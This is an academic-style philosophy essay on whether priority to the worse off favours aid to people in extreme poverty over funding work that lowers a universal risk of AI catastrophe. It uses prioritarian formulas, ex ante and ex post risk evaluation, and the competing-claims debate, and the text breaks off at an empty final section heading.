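# Extreme poverty, universal AI risk and priority to the worse off

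## The choice between aid and AI risk reduction

Several moral views give priority to the worse off. They hold that when two people would gain equally in health, happiness or whatever else makes a life go well, the gain to the worse-off person matters more. Part of the appeal of aid to the very poor does not depend on this priority, because a hundred dollars does more for someone who can barely buy food than for someone with savings.

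Giving extra weight to the worse off fits easily with giving to the poor, but it is harder to apply to a danger that rich and poor share. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, and donors can fund work meant to make this less likely. Such work would benefit the rich as well as the poor. A donor with a fixed sum faces a choice between helping people in extreme poverty and slightly lowering a risk of death that everyone faces. The question is whether the extra weight for the worse off favours aid, and if so by how much.

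Philosophers have considered similar choices. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist who can fund either a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients from death or AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe for a country of 100 million people. On average the research saves fifty lives, forty more than the treatment. Curran doesn't specify that the patients are poor, but *If contractualism, then AMF*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, a group that studies how to direct charitable money, does consider poverty. It compares a large donation to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which hands out bednets, with one that very slightly reduces the probability of human extinction. It asks what a donor who chose the second could say to a desperately poor person whose child may die as a result.

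Much of both works concerns people who do not yet exist. The question is simpler when limited to people alive today, because everyone who could benefit from either option already exists and has a life to lose.

### Who is extremely poor

The usual definition of extreme poverty comes from the World Bank. Its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the threshold at 3.00 "international dollars" per person per day at 2021 prices, replacing the earlier 2.15. The World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* explains that the conversion uses purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates that adjust for price differences between countries. The figure therefore already accounts for lower prices in poor countries, so a person on the line can consume each day roughly what three dollars would have bought in the United States in 2021.

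World Bank staff set the extreme poverty line by converting the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries to international dollars, taking the median, which was Burkina Faso's at 3.04 dollars, and rounding it to 3 dollars. Such national lines typically reflect the cost of basic food, clothing and shelter. For a family of six, the typical size of an extremely poor household, the line is about 675 dollars a month at 2026 prices, according to Мінфін's *Світовий банк пояснив, чому рівень крайньої бідності $3 досі необхідний* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary of a World Bank article.

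According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, some 811 million people, about one in ten, live in extreme poverty in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. *Poverty* also warns that the number will be higher in 2030 than now unless growth per person picks up. Extreme poverty is increasingly concentrated in Sub-Saharan Africa and in places in conflict. Meanwhile, Мінфін reports that official development assistance has fallen roughly 30 percent over two years. It also reports an estimate that the remaining aid, if all of it were paid out as efficient cash transfers, would cover a third of the cost of ending extreme poverty.

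The poverty line measures what a household can consume now. It does not measure how long its members will live or how good their lives are, so a separate argument has to establish how much worse off they are in the sense that matters morally.

### Claims and how to compare them

Much of the debate is framed in terms of claims. Curran says that a person has a claim to help, which Curran also calls a "complaint", when one available option would make her better off than another would. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, retold by Rethink Priorities, a technician named Jones has touched exposed wires in the room that transmits the World Cup final, and the current is causing him great pain. Freeing him means cutting the broadcast for ten minutes. Jones has a claim to have the broadcast cut. Every viewer has a much weaker claim to an uninterrupted match, and a person who is asleep has no claim. Claims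 compete when no available option satisfies them all.

The strength of a person's claim to help depends at least on how much they would gain. Many philosophers think it also depends on *baseline well-being*, meaning how well off the person would be without the help. Suppose a pill would spare each of two people an identical day of pain, and one is otherwise healthy while the other has been ill for years. They would benefit equally, but the person who has been ill has a lower baseline. On the account Alex Voorhoeve (2014) defends in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, a claim is stronger the larger the gain and, according to *On Limited Aggregation*, the lower the baseline, so the person who has been ill has the stronger claim.

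Help is rarely certain to work, so most authors count its *expected benefit*, which is the size of the benefit multiplied by the probability that it arrives. A drug with a one-in-ten chance of adding twenty years to a life has an expected benefit of two years. On the view Rethink Priorities favour, the strength of a person's claim to help depends at least partly on how much the help would improve their expected well-being.

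Another case from Rethink Priorities illustrates the disagreement over numbers. Amy has a 0.5 probability of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a probability of 0.01. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or the risk of all 200. *Aggregation* adds up the claims on each side. It favors helping the 200, whose risks sum to two expected deaths, compared with half a death for Amy. *Pairwise comparison* compares one person's claim with one other person's, without adding claims together. It favors helping Amy, because her risk is fifty times that of any of the others. Rethink Priorities conclude that the rescuer should probably help Amy.

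Few people accept either always aggregating claims or never aggregating them. Voorhoeve starts from two judgments that he thinks many people share: it is right to let one person die in order to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden, but wrong to do so in order to spare any number of people a very minor harm. *Limited aggregation* tries to keep both judgments by letting weaker claims add up against a stronger one only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. The two examples don't settle whether a person's tiny risk of being killed by AI is relevant, in this sense, to a poor child's more substantial risk of dying from malaria.

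The last two terms, *ex ante* and *ex post*, describe standpoints for judging a risky act. Judging it ex ante means looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Judging it ex post means looking at how people fare in each possible outcome, then weighting the outcomes by their probability. Rethink Priorities illustrate the difference with the philosopher Johann Frick's example of mass vaccination, in which a vaccine protects children against a dangerous disease but very occasionally does grave harm. Accepting the vaccine improves every child's prospects, so ex ante no child has grounds to object. Ex post, some children will almost certainly suffer the harm, and they seem to have a complaint.

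The two standpoints diverge on aid and AI risk because the two interventions have different ranges of possible outcomes. If 10,000 bednets each lower a different child's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, independently of the rest, they save ten children on average and almost certainly save at least one, though nobody can tell which children they will save. Reducing the risk of a universal catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise makes no difference to whether anyone lives. Curran makes the same point about her own case, in which the research saves fifty lives on average although no possible outcome contains fifty deaths.

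The standpoint also affects the baseline. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, a child without a bed net may have good prospects of growing old, but if she dies for lack of one, she has had almost no life. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off has to decide which of these descriptions determines how badly off she is.

### Three people and two forms of aid

In a simplified example, a person's lifetime well-being is the number of years she lives multiplied by her quality of life, where 1 is an excellent year and 0 is a year that adds nothing to her well-being. Three imagined people represent the groups at issue. Two are extremely poor, each with a quality of life of 0.5 and a lifespan of 65 years. The third is rich, with a quality of life of 0.9 and a lifespan of 80 years.

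| Person | Age now | Lifetime well-being if death comes now | Lifetime well-being with a full lifespan | Loss from death now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor child | 2 | 1 | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| Poor adult | 30 | 15 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Rich adult | 40 | 36 | 72 | 36 |

The figures are stipulated, so anything computed from them is only an illustration. They assume, for instance, that the poor child stays poor all her life and that quality never varies with age. Derek Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, also used illustrative numbers when discussing Thomas Nagel's case of a family that must move either to the city or to a suburb. The first child would have 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb; the second child would have 10 and 9. Parfit warned that such figures "misleadingly suggest precision". He meant them to show only that the choice matters much more to the first child, while the second is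 far worse off wherever the family goes.

Before any priority is given to the worse off, the rich adult has the most to lose from an AI catastrophe, because forty more years at a quality of 0.9 come to 36. The poor child loses seven-eighths as much, since her many remaining years nearly make up for their lower quality, and the poor adult loses a little under half as much. But if all three die now, the rich adult has already had 36, which is more than either poor person gets from a full lifespan, while the child has had 1. So the person who loses the most is also the best off of the three over a whole life. Ranking the three by the size of their loss therefore gives a quite different order from ranking them by how little they have had.

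The example includes two forms of aid. A *bednet* lowers the poor child's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. She would lose 31.5 if she died, so the expected benefit is 0.0315. A *cash transfer* raises the poor adult's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.55 for ten years. He is certain to gain 0.5, which raises his lifetime total from 32.5 to 33.

On these numbers, the transfer gives its recipient about sixteen times the expected benefit that the net gives the child. This does not rank charities, because the example fixes what each form of aid does for one recipient and leaves out what it costs. The money for one transfer of that size might buy a great many nets. The example does show a difference in kind between a small chance of averting an enormous loss and a modest but certain improvement.

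AI risk reduction belongs on the first side of that divide. If a donation lowered universal AI risk by 1 in 1,000, the poor child would gain 0.0315, the same as from the net, since she would escape the same death with the same probability. The poor adult would gain 0.0175 and the rich adult 0.036. But nobody should expect a donation to achieve that much. Rethink Priorities say it is common to assume that efforts against extinction might reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000, which would give the child a tenth of the benefit of a net. At the reduction Curran stipulates, five in ten million, she would get one two-thousandth of it. Rethink Priorities accept that if the risk is high enough and a donor can reduce it by enough, reducing AI risk is better than aid even for someone who compares people one at a time. They also note that estimates of the risk differ enormously.

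Reducing everyone's risk of death by one in ten thousand would avert 800,000 deaths in expectation across the roughly eight billion people alive, far more than even a very large consignment of nets would avert. The rich account for only part of that total, because the risk also falls for the 811 million people in extreme poverty.

The Priority View, which Parfit defended, gives a benefit more weight the lower its recipient's absolute level of well-being. The competing-claims view instead bases the extra weight on comparisons between different people who cannot all be helped. It grew out of Otsuka and Voorhoeve's challenge to Parfit in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). Curran and Rethink Priorities argue from individual claims that donors should help the people they can most surely benefit, whom Rethink Priorities takes to be the global poor. Others hold that reducing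 a risk shared by everyone can outweigh aid, and Nick Bostrom argues that priority to the worse off favours faster development of AI. These positions differ on four questions: whether a claim's urgency depends on a person's present deprivation or on how much she stands to lose; whether to judge who is worse off over a whole life or at a particular time; how much worse off the extreme poor really are; and how to combine priority with probability. Parfit took up the last question in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, asking how much actual benefits matter compared with expectable ones.

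## The Priority View and how it handles risk

### Why priority rather than equality

Parfit named the Priority View in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995), where he develops it from Nagel's case of a family choosing between a city and a suburb. One child has a painful handicap and could get special treatment in the city. His healthy sibling would gain more from the suburb, but Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the child who is worse off. Parfit asks what could justify that judgment.

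One possible justification is that inequality is bad in itself, so the move to the city does some good just by narrowing the gap between the children. Parfit raises the *levelling-down objection* to this view. If inequality is bad in itself, then a natural disaster that leaves the better off with no more than anyone else, and helps nobody, is in one way a change for the better. By the same reasoning, if some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be in one way an improvement. Parfit thinks this objection has great force but does not call it decisive. Some egalitarians accept the implication. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but adds that equality is not all that matters.

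On the Priority View, the move's benefit to the handicapped child matters more because his own life is going badly, and it would matter just as much if he had no healthy sibling. Parfit compares being badly off with being at a high altitude, where people find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. It also makes no difference whether the people concerned belong to the same community or have ever heard of each other, so the view applies to a donor and a stranger on another continent without further argument.

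Parfit later added a case with no inequality. In one world fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony, and in another a billion people each suffer one minute. The billion suffer slightly more in total, but Parfit thinks the world of fifteen is clearly worse. Egalitarians cannot explain why, since everyone within each world is equally badly off, but prioritarians can say that suffering counts for more when it falls on people who are already far worse off.

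### Money and well-being

Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, also favour giving to the poor, because the same sum usually benefits them more than it would benefit the rich. This is the *diminishing marginal utility* of money. Parfit argues that well-being itself has *diminishing marginal moral importance*, meaning that a gain of the same size in well-being matters less the better off its recipient is. This is a moral principle that, for those who accept it, always holds, while the diminishing marginal utility of money is an empirical generalisation with exceptions.

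Both claims apply to the cash transfer in the three-person example. The poor adult gains 0.5 in lifetime well-being from a sum that would probably have done much less for the rich adult, and a utilitarian fully accounts for that difference. A prioritarian adds that the gain of 0.5 matters more because it goes to the poor adult.

Diminishing marginal utility gives no reason to favor the poor when the benefit is a lower risk of death. The rich adult has about twice as much to lose as the poor adult, so reducing the poor adult's risk can count for more only if benefits to the worse off have greater moral weight.

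Parfit left to judgment how much extra weight benefits to the worse off should get. He denied that this priority is absolute, holding that a large enough benefit to someone well off can outweigh a small one to someone badly off.

### A formula for priority

Economists and legal scholars who apply the view to public policy need a more precise version of it. In Matthew Adler's version, from *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, each person's lifetime well-being is a number, *w*. A function *g* transforms that number, and the value of an outcome is the sum of *g(w)* over everyone. The function must be strictly increasing, so that it is always better for a person to have more well-being, and strictly concave, so that each further unit of well-being adds less value. If *g(w)* were equal to *w*, the formula would be utilitarian.

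Many concave functions would do. A common choice is the Atkinson family, after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

*g(w)* = *w*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or the natural logarithm of *w* when γ = 1

The weight on a small gain is the slope of this curve, *w*^(−γ). The number γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. If one person has half the lifetime well-being of another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts 2^γ times as much. The two gains count equally when γ is 0, and the worse-off person's gain counts twice as much when γ is 1 and four times as much when γ is 2. The poor adult with a full lifespan has a lifetime well-being of 32.5 and the rich adult has 72, so a small gain to the poor adult counts about 1.5 times as much as the same gain to the rich adult when γ is 0.5, 2.2 times when γ is 1, and 4.9 times when γ is 2.

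Parfit did not use the formula, but his cases help show what these values of γ imply. He imagined a world divided by an ocean nobody has crossed, with half the people at 100 and half at 200, and compared it with one where everyone is at 145. The average falls from 150 to 145, but he thought a prioritarian could still prefer the equal world. With γ at 0.5, the divided world is as good as one where everyone is at 145.7, so it is very slightly better than the equal world. With γ at 1, it is only as good as one where everyone is at 141, so the equal world is better. Favouring the city in Nagel's family case requires much stronger priority. On Parfit's figures, where the healthy child loses 5 by moving to the city and the other child gains 1, the formula favours the city only if γ is above roughly 1.9.

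The Atkinson weights depend on ratios, so they need a meaningful zero. Adding ten units to everyone's total would leave every gain and loss the same size but change how much each counts. In the three-person example, zero is a life with no well-being, and a short life is close to it.

### Adding risk

The formula so far ranks outcomes, but donors choose between risks. Suppose a person has a probability *p* of dying now and will otherwise live a full lifespan. *Ex post* prioritarianism applies *g* to each outcome and then takes the expectation:

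*p* × *g*(total if she dies now) + (1 − *p*) × *g*(total with a full lifespan)

*Ex ante* prioritarianism takes the expectation of well-being first and applies *g* to the result:

*g*(*p* × total if she dies now + (1 − *p*) × total with a full lifespan)

A utilitarian gets the same answer on the ex post and ex ante versions, but a prioritarian does not, because *g* is curved. On the ex post version, cutting the risk by a small amount is worth that amount multiplied by the difference between *g* for a full life and *g* for the life cut short. On the ex ante version, it is worth that amount multiplied by the unweighted loss and by the weight at the person's expected total. If the risk is small, her expected total is almost the same as her total for a full life.

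The table shows the weighted loss from dying now for the three imagined people. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5 and the logarithm to γ = 1.

| Person | Unweighted loss | Ex post, square root | Ex post, logarithm | Ex ante, logarithm, small risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor child | 31.5 | 4.70 | 3.48 | 0.97 |
| Poor adult | 17.5 | 1.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Rich adult | 36 | 2.49 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

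The value of a reduction in risk is the entry multiplied by the size of the reduction. Lowering the child's risk by 1 in 1,000 is worth 0.00348 on the ex post version with a logarithm, whether the danger is malaria or AI. The square-root and logarithmic figures use different scales, so the meaningful comparisons are between people in the same column. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

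The poor child moves ahead of the rich adult with only a small degree of priority to the worse off. A γ of about 0.1 is enough ex post, or about 0.17 ex ante.

The poor adult loses less than half as much as the rich adult, so each unit of his loss has to count for a little over twice as much as each unit of hers for the two losses to count equally. Averaged over the years at stake, the square root gives his units about 1.5 times the weight of hers, so his loss counts for less overall. The logarithm gives them about 2.3 times the weight, so his loss counts for slightly more. The two losses count equally when γ is about 0.87 ex post and about 0.91 ex ante.

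The poor adult's narrow lead comes from his being thirty while the rich adult is forty, not from his low quality of life. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) points out that when γ is 1, ex post prioritarianism puts the same value on reducing risk for two people of the same age and with the same chances of survival if one's well-being is always a fixed multiple of the other's. Halving the quality of every year halves both a person's lifetime total if he dies and his total if he lives, and under the logarithm the value of saving him depends only on the ratio between the two. A poor forty-year-old with the same lifespan of 65 would score 0.49 and fall behind the rich adult.

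A lower quality of life, taken alone, therefore makes a person's survival count for more only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is below 1, preventing the richer person's death counts for more when two people are otherwise alike, because the poorer person loses less by dying and the extra weight on that loss does not make up the difference. When the benefit is survival rather than income, moderate priority to the worse off mostly favours the young and does not automatically favour the poor.

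### Why the ex post version magnifies early death

With the logarithm, the poor child's ex post figure is 3.48, about 3.6 times her ex ante figure of 0.97. The two adults' ex post figures are only about 1.4 times their ex ante figures. The child's ratio is higher because the ex post version is based on the outcome in which she has died at two with a lifetime total of 1. At that level a small gain counts 32.5 times as much as it would at the end of a full life, and the first years she would get back receive close to that weight. The ex ante version is based on her prospects instead. While her risk is small, her expected lifetime total is almost 32.5, the same as the poor adult's, so each unit she stands to lose gets the same weight as each unit of his. With a logarithm and a small risk, the ex ante figure is the share of a person's life that is still to come: 63 years of 65 for the child,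 35 of 65 for the poor adult and 40 of 80 for the rich adult.

The ex post figure becomes extreme for the youngest children. A poor one-month-old would lose hardly more well-being than the two-year-old, but with a logarithm her death counts almost twice as much, at 6.66, and the figure grows without limit as age approaches zero. Many people would hesitate to say that a death at one month is so much worse than a death at two years. Adler discusses infant deaths separately, and the same caution is sensible with any result that depends heavily on the poor child.

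Both versions do imply that it makes no difference whether people die together or separately, because each adds up figures worked out for one person at a time. Under the underlying condition, which Adler calls Decomposability, two policies are equally good if every individual faces the same probabilities of the same levels of well-being under both. A 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies at once therefore counts the same as a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of death for each person. If only people alive today are considered, anyone who thinks the shared catastrophe is worse needs a reason that neither version provides.

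### The objection to ex post prioritarianism

Ex post prioritarianism can recommend an act that is worse in prospect for everyone it affects. In one of Parfit's cases, a stranger named Tom, who can't be asked what he prefers, is equally likely to be very badly off, at a level of 10, or very well off, at 80. One act would raise him to 20 if he is badly off, and another would raise him to 91 if he is well off. The first gives him an expected level of 50 and the second 50.5, so the second is better for him in prospect. Nobody else is affected, but ex post prioritarianism favours the first, whether it uses a square root or a logarithm. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection to the Priority View starts from a choice of this kind.

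The same thing can happen with aid. Suppose a donor could buy 10,000 bednets or, for the price of each net, raise one poor child's lifetime well-being by 0.05 for certain. Each child would have better prospects with the certain gain, since a net's expected benefit is only 0.0315. But with a logarithm, a net is worth 0.0035 ex post and the certain gain about 0.0015, so the nets rank higher under the formula.

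Parfit begins his reply with a case in which one of two people, Tom or Ted, is very badly off and the other is very well off, but nobody knows which. Helping whoever is well off is better in prospect for both of them, but it is certain to be worse for the one who is badly off. Parfit does not see why it should matter that we don't know which of them that is. His argument applies well to the nets, because about ten of the 10,000 children will die at age two without them, and those ten would have got almost nothing from the alternative.

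This argument fits a shared catastrophe less well, because it isn't certain that anyone will end up badly off. Parfit thinks the same conclusion holds when Tom and Ted are bound to fare alike, and when Tom is the only person affected, but he gives a different argument for these cases. He says that when we decide for someone whose wishes we don't know, we should be more cautious than that person might reasonably be on his own behalf. If Tom could tell us that he preferred the gamble, respect for his autonomy might require us to accept it. This reasoning seems reasonable for a doctor treating an unconscious patient, but it carries less weight when the risk is to billions of people, many of whom could say what they want.

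Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (2001) gives a more general answer. He treats the priority weights as part of morality, not prudence, which concerns only what is good for the person herself. A prospect can then be better for each person and still be morally worse. He keeps the principle that whatever is better for some and worse for nobody is better overall, but applies it only to outcomes, not to uncertain prospects. Adler similarly finds the principle compelling for outcomes and far less so for prospects, though he concedes that most theorists in his field probably disagree.

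### The objection to ex ante prioritarianism

Ex ante prioritarianism avoids that objection, since it never ranks an option as worse when it gives everyone better prospects. But it can fail to take account of how people end up. Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* gives the example of a change in climate that is certain to do harm, though nobody knows who will suffer it. If everyone might gain or lose, each person's expected well-being may be no lower than before. On an ex ante view the change then counts as harmless, even though the result will count as catastrophic on the same view once it arrives.

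For example, two people can each have 50 for certain, or they can let a coin toss decide which of them gets 97 and which gets 5. The toss gives each of them an expected 51, so the ex ante version favours it. But a prioritarian using a square root or a logarithm ranks either outcome of the toss below both people having 50.

Adler argues against ex ante prioritarianism from a principle he calls Dominance, on which one policy is better than another if every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second. Everyone who judges acts by their consequences would accept that the first policy is better if they knew exactly what each policy would bring about. In the coin case, they do not know who will get 97, but they know which policy will have the better outcome. Adler finds it hard to see why not knowing who will get 97 should change the choice.

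The coin case also shows that prioritarians cannot avoid both objections. Anyone who ranks 50 each above both unequal outcomes must give up either Dominance or the principle that a prospect better for everyone is better overall. Adler and Rabinowicz give up the second, which seems the smaller loss because neither person will ever have the expected level of 51.

Prospects still seem to matter. Suppose Jack and Jill will both die at forty unless cured, and a doctor can cure only one of them, who will then live to eighty. The ex post version gives the doctor no reason to toss a coin, since one of them will live to forty and the other to eighty whatever she does. Parfit thinks she ought to toss it, because this gives both of them a life expectancy of sixty instead of leaving one with no chance of a cure. He therefore restates the Priority View so that a benefit or an expected benefit matters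 more the worse off a person is *or can expect to be*. With the logarithm, combining actual and expected well-being in this way would put the poor child's loss between 0.97 and 3.48, but Parfit gives no rule for how to weight the two.

### Whether well-being has a measure of its own

All these calculations assume that *w* measures how good a life is for the person living it, before any moral weight is applied. The philosopher John Broome doubted that prioritarians could find such a measure, and Hilary Greaves has raised the same kind of challenge. Rabinowicz explains the difficulty using a theorem of Broome's that has three assumptions. The first is that comparisons of which prospect is better for a given person obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk. The second is that comparisons of which prospect is better overall obey them too.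 The third is that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. It follows that the overall value of a prospect is a sum of utilities, one for each person, and that each person's utility correctly ranks the prospects for that person.

The result looks like utilitarianism, with no room for *g*. A prioritarian can answer that the utilities in the theorem are amounts of well-being that the moral weight has already transformed, so each is *g(w)* rather than *w*. But then *w* has to come from somewhere else. It must rank every prospect for the person in the same order as *g(w)* does, so comparing which prospects are better for her could never distinguish the two. "Her gain is smaller but matters more" and "her gain is larger" might therefore be two descriptions of the same thing.

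Parfit believed the challenge could be met but did not try to meet it. He observed that it threatens egalitarians just as much, because they too think that a smaller benefit can improve an outcome more than a larger one. One way to meet it is to judge whether moving from one level of well-being to another is a bigger improvement for someone than moving from a third to a fourth, and to judge separately which change does more moral good. Rabinowicz doubts that we can make enough of these comparisons, although Adler's method of measuring well-being uses them, together with comparisons of lotteries.

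Rabinowicz prefers, as he did in *Prioritarianism for prospects* (2002), to reject the theorem's third assumption, which ex post prioritarians have to reject anyway. Without that assumption, what is best for a person can differ from what is morally best, and this difference gives *w* and *g* separate meanings. Saying that 50 is halfway between 20 and 80 means that, for the person's own sake, 50 for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of 20 or 80. Comparing the same gamble morally with certain outcomes then reveals *g*. If *g* is a square root, the gamble is morally only as good as 45 for certain, and if *g* is a logarithm, only as good as 40. Ex ante prioritarians keep the third assumption but escape the theorem because their overall rankings violate the second, as their preference for tossing a coin between Jack and Jill shows.

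This is a good answer to the charge that the Priority View has no content. But it makes the size of the priority depend on how much caution is reasonable for a person's own sake, and Parfit and Rabinowicz are hard to reconcile on that point. Parfit thought that someone in Tom's position could rationally choose the safer act for himself, even though it has a lower expected benefit for him. If such caution is part of what is good for a person, and not merely permissible, then some of the extra weight on the poor child's early death should be counted in *w*, as a larger loss to her, and less of it is priority to the worse off.

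## The competing-claims view and what sets the strength of a claim

Parfit and Rabinowicz disagree about how much caution is reasonable for one person's own sake, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve's 2009 argument against the Priority View concerns the same question. They think that when only one person's interests are at stake, a stranger may choose what is best for that person in prospect. They give extra weight to the worse off only when helping one person means not helping another. If they are right, some of the weight that the ex post formula puts on an early death has no justification, which changes how much a lower risk of death is worth to a poor person.

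### One patient and many patients

The argument starts with a single patient, whose case *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) retells. She is equally likely to develop a very severe impairment or a slight one. The very severe impairment would keep her in bed except for part of the day, when other people could help her into a chair or push her in a wheelchair. The slight one would only limit how far she can walk without difficulty. She can have only one of two treatments, and she has to take it before anyone knows which impairment she will get. Each treatment works on only one of the impairments. The first would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that she could sit up but would still need help to move about. The second would cure the slight impairment completely.

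The patient is indifferent between the treatments. On a standard measure of well-being, based on a person's considered preferences between gambles, both therefore have the same expected benefit for her. Otsuka and Voorhoeve hold that a stranger choosing for her, while disregarding how well off everyone else is, could reasonably be indifferent too.

Now suppose the stranger has to choose one treatment for a whole group. Half will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one, and all have the same preferences as the single patient. The average benefit is still the same for both treatments, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve think indifference is no longer reasonable. They think the stranger should treat the very severe impairment, and Porter notes that people in a survey they cite made the same judgement.

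Prioritarians agree about the group, but they have to say the same about the single patient, because any extra weight for the worse off makes relieving the very severe impairment count for more than curing the slight one. The Priority View can favour relieving the very severe impairment even when curing the slight one would be somewhat better for her in prospect and she would rationally prefer it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this unreasonable.

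They have a second argument, which does not require expected benefit to be the right standard for one person. However much extra weight prioritarians give to a patient's possible losses, there will be some gamble in which her possible gain only just justifies her possible loss. If instead one person has the chance of the gain and someone else bears the risk of the loss, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the gamble is wrong, because the person who may lose has no chance of gaining anything and would end up worse off than the person who may gain. Ex post prioritarians cannot agree, because their weights depend on levels of well-being, which are the same in both cases.

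### Two children with poor sight

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, put numbers on a case of this kind. Albert and Bob are ten years old and have poor sight, which puts each at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is life with excellent vision. A stranger can intervene to keep both at 0.8. If she doesn't, one of two equally likely outcomes will follow. In one version of the case, Albert either gains full sight or loses some of his sight, while Bob stays as he is. In the other version, either Bob gains full sight or Albert loses some of his. The table shows the outcomes if she does not intervene, for a loss of 0.1.

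| Who bears the gamble | If the gain comes | If the loss comes | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert alone | Albert 1, Bob 0.8 | Albert 0.7, Bob 0.8 | Albert 0.85, Bob 0.8 |
| Bob may gain, Albert may lose | Albert 0.8, Bob 1 | Albert 0.7, Bob 0.8 | Albert 0.75, Bob 0.9 |

In both versions, one child has 1 and the other has 0.8 if the gain comes, and one has 0.7 and the other has 0.8 if the loss comes. Anyone who evaluates the outcomes one at a time, without asking which child is at which level, has to treat the two versions alike. That includes utilitarians and ex post prioritarians. It also includes egalitarians who care only about how unequal the outcomes are, so this is not simply an argument for equality. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey add that combining these views would not distinguish the versions either, since they are equally good on each view.

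Albert's prospects do differ. When he bears the whole gamble, he can expect 0.85 and has an even chance of ending up worse off than Bob. When Bob has the chance of the gain, Albert can expect only 0.75 and will certainly end up worse off than Bob. In the first version, the stranger can tell Albert that she did the best she could for him. Her justification is much weaker in the second, because she has to admit that she let him run the risk for the sake of Bob, who would be better off than him whatever happened.

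Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey see two ways to take account of this difference. The first is that egalitarians can object to unequal chances as well as to unequal outcomes. In another of their cases, both boys will go blind without treatment. One treatment would put Albert at 1 and Bob at 0.65. The other would put one boy at 0.95 and the other at 0.6, with each boy equally likely to be the better off. Someone who thinks equal chances are fair in themselves has a reason to choose the second treatment, even though both the better-off boy and the worse-off boy would end up slightly worse off than under the first. But some philosophers, including David Wasserman, think that equal chances matter only as a safeguard against favouritism. The second way is the *Competing Claims View*, which can explain the difference between the two versions without settling that dispute.

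### Replies from prioritarians

Roger Crisp defended the Priority View in 2011, and a special issue of *Utilitas* took up the argument a year later. In their reply to Crisp, as elsewhere, Otsuka and Voorhoeve limit the appeal to expected interests. According to Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, it is appropriate to do what is in a person's expected interest at least when we consider the people involved in isolation from others, and either only one person is involved or everyone in the gamble will end up equally well off. It may not be appropriate in other cases.

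Porter does not share the judgement about the single patient. He finds nothing counterintuitive in treating the very severe impairment, even if she would slightly prefer the other treatment, because this saves her from the risk of spending her life mostly in bed. He also doubts that survey evidence supports Otsuka and Voorhoeve. The research they cite asked people to rate health conditions on a scale from death to normal health, both for themselves and for someone else, and found no significant difference between the two ratings. But rating how bad a condition is for someone differs from judging which treatment a third party ought to give her.

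Porter then argues that Otsuka and Voorhoeve misdescribe their own objection. They accuse prioritarians of ignoring the *separateness of persons*, the fact that a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a loss. Utilitarians often face this objection because they accept a loss to someone very badly off whenever it brings a slightly larger gain to someone very well off. Prioritarians require more than a slightly larger gain, so Porter thinks they handle conflicts between people acceptably. Porter concludes that the objection must be that prioritarians neglect the *unity of the individual*, the fact that the possible gain and the possible loss belong to the same person.

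He grants that this unity gives the stranger something to say to the patient, but denies that it settles what justice requires. Suppose Emma has killed someone and deserves ten years in prison. We could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom, which averages seven and a half years. The gamble may improve Emma's prospects, but people who think she deserves ten years won't see that as a reason to offer it. Similarly, a prioritarian who thinks distributive justice is about protecting people from bad outcomes can disregard the patient's better prospects.

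The comparison with punishment is not very close. A stranger choosing a treatment is trying to benefit the patient, while most people who believe in deserved punishment do not think its purpose is to benefit the criminal. Porter anticipates this and cites Hegel, who thought that punishment honours the criminal, but that is an unusual view. He also accepts that on his account it would be unjust to give the patient the treatment with the higher expected benefit. Still, he seems right that the argument depends heavily on a judgement about one patient that many prioritarians will not share.

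Parfit reports from correspondence that Otsuka and Voorhoeve's claim is narrower than it first appears, because they think indifference is reasonable only while the stranger sets other people aside. Voorhoeve compares this to Galileo's setting aside air resistance to consider gravity alone. In the real world, someone with a very severe impairment will probably be worse off than most people, which would give egalitarians their own reason to relieve it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve might therefore agree with prioritarians about what to do and object only to the prioritarian explanation.

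Parfit accepts the test and imagines a world where everyone's fates are tied together, so inequality is impossible. Either everyone will suffer greatly or everyone will be happy, with equal probability. We can either relieve some of the suffering, if it comes, or add a slightly larger amount to the happiness, if that comes. Parfit thinks we have a stronger reason to relieve the suffering, although doing so would not reduce any inequality. Voorhoeve replies that there may be special reasons to relieve suffering that do not come from the Priority View, since people can be in pain when their lives are going well overall and free of pain when their lives are going badly.

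This imagined world resembles a universal AI catastrophe more closely than the case of one patient does, because in both everyone lives or dies together. But the resemblance is incomplete, because people who die at the same moment have had very different lives.

### Can the Priority View accept the shift?

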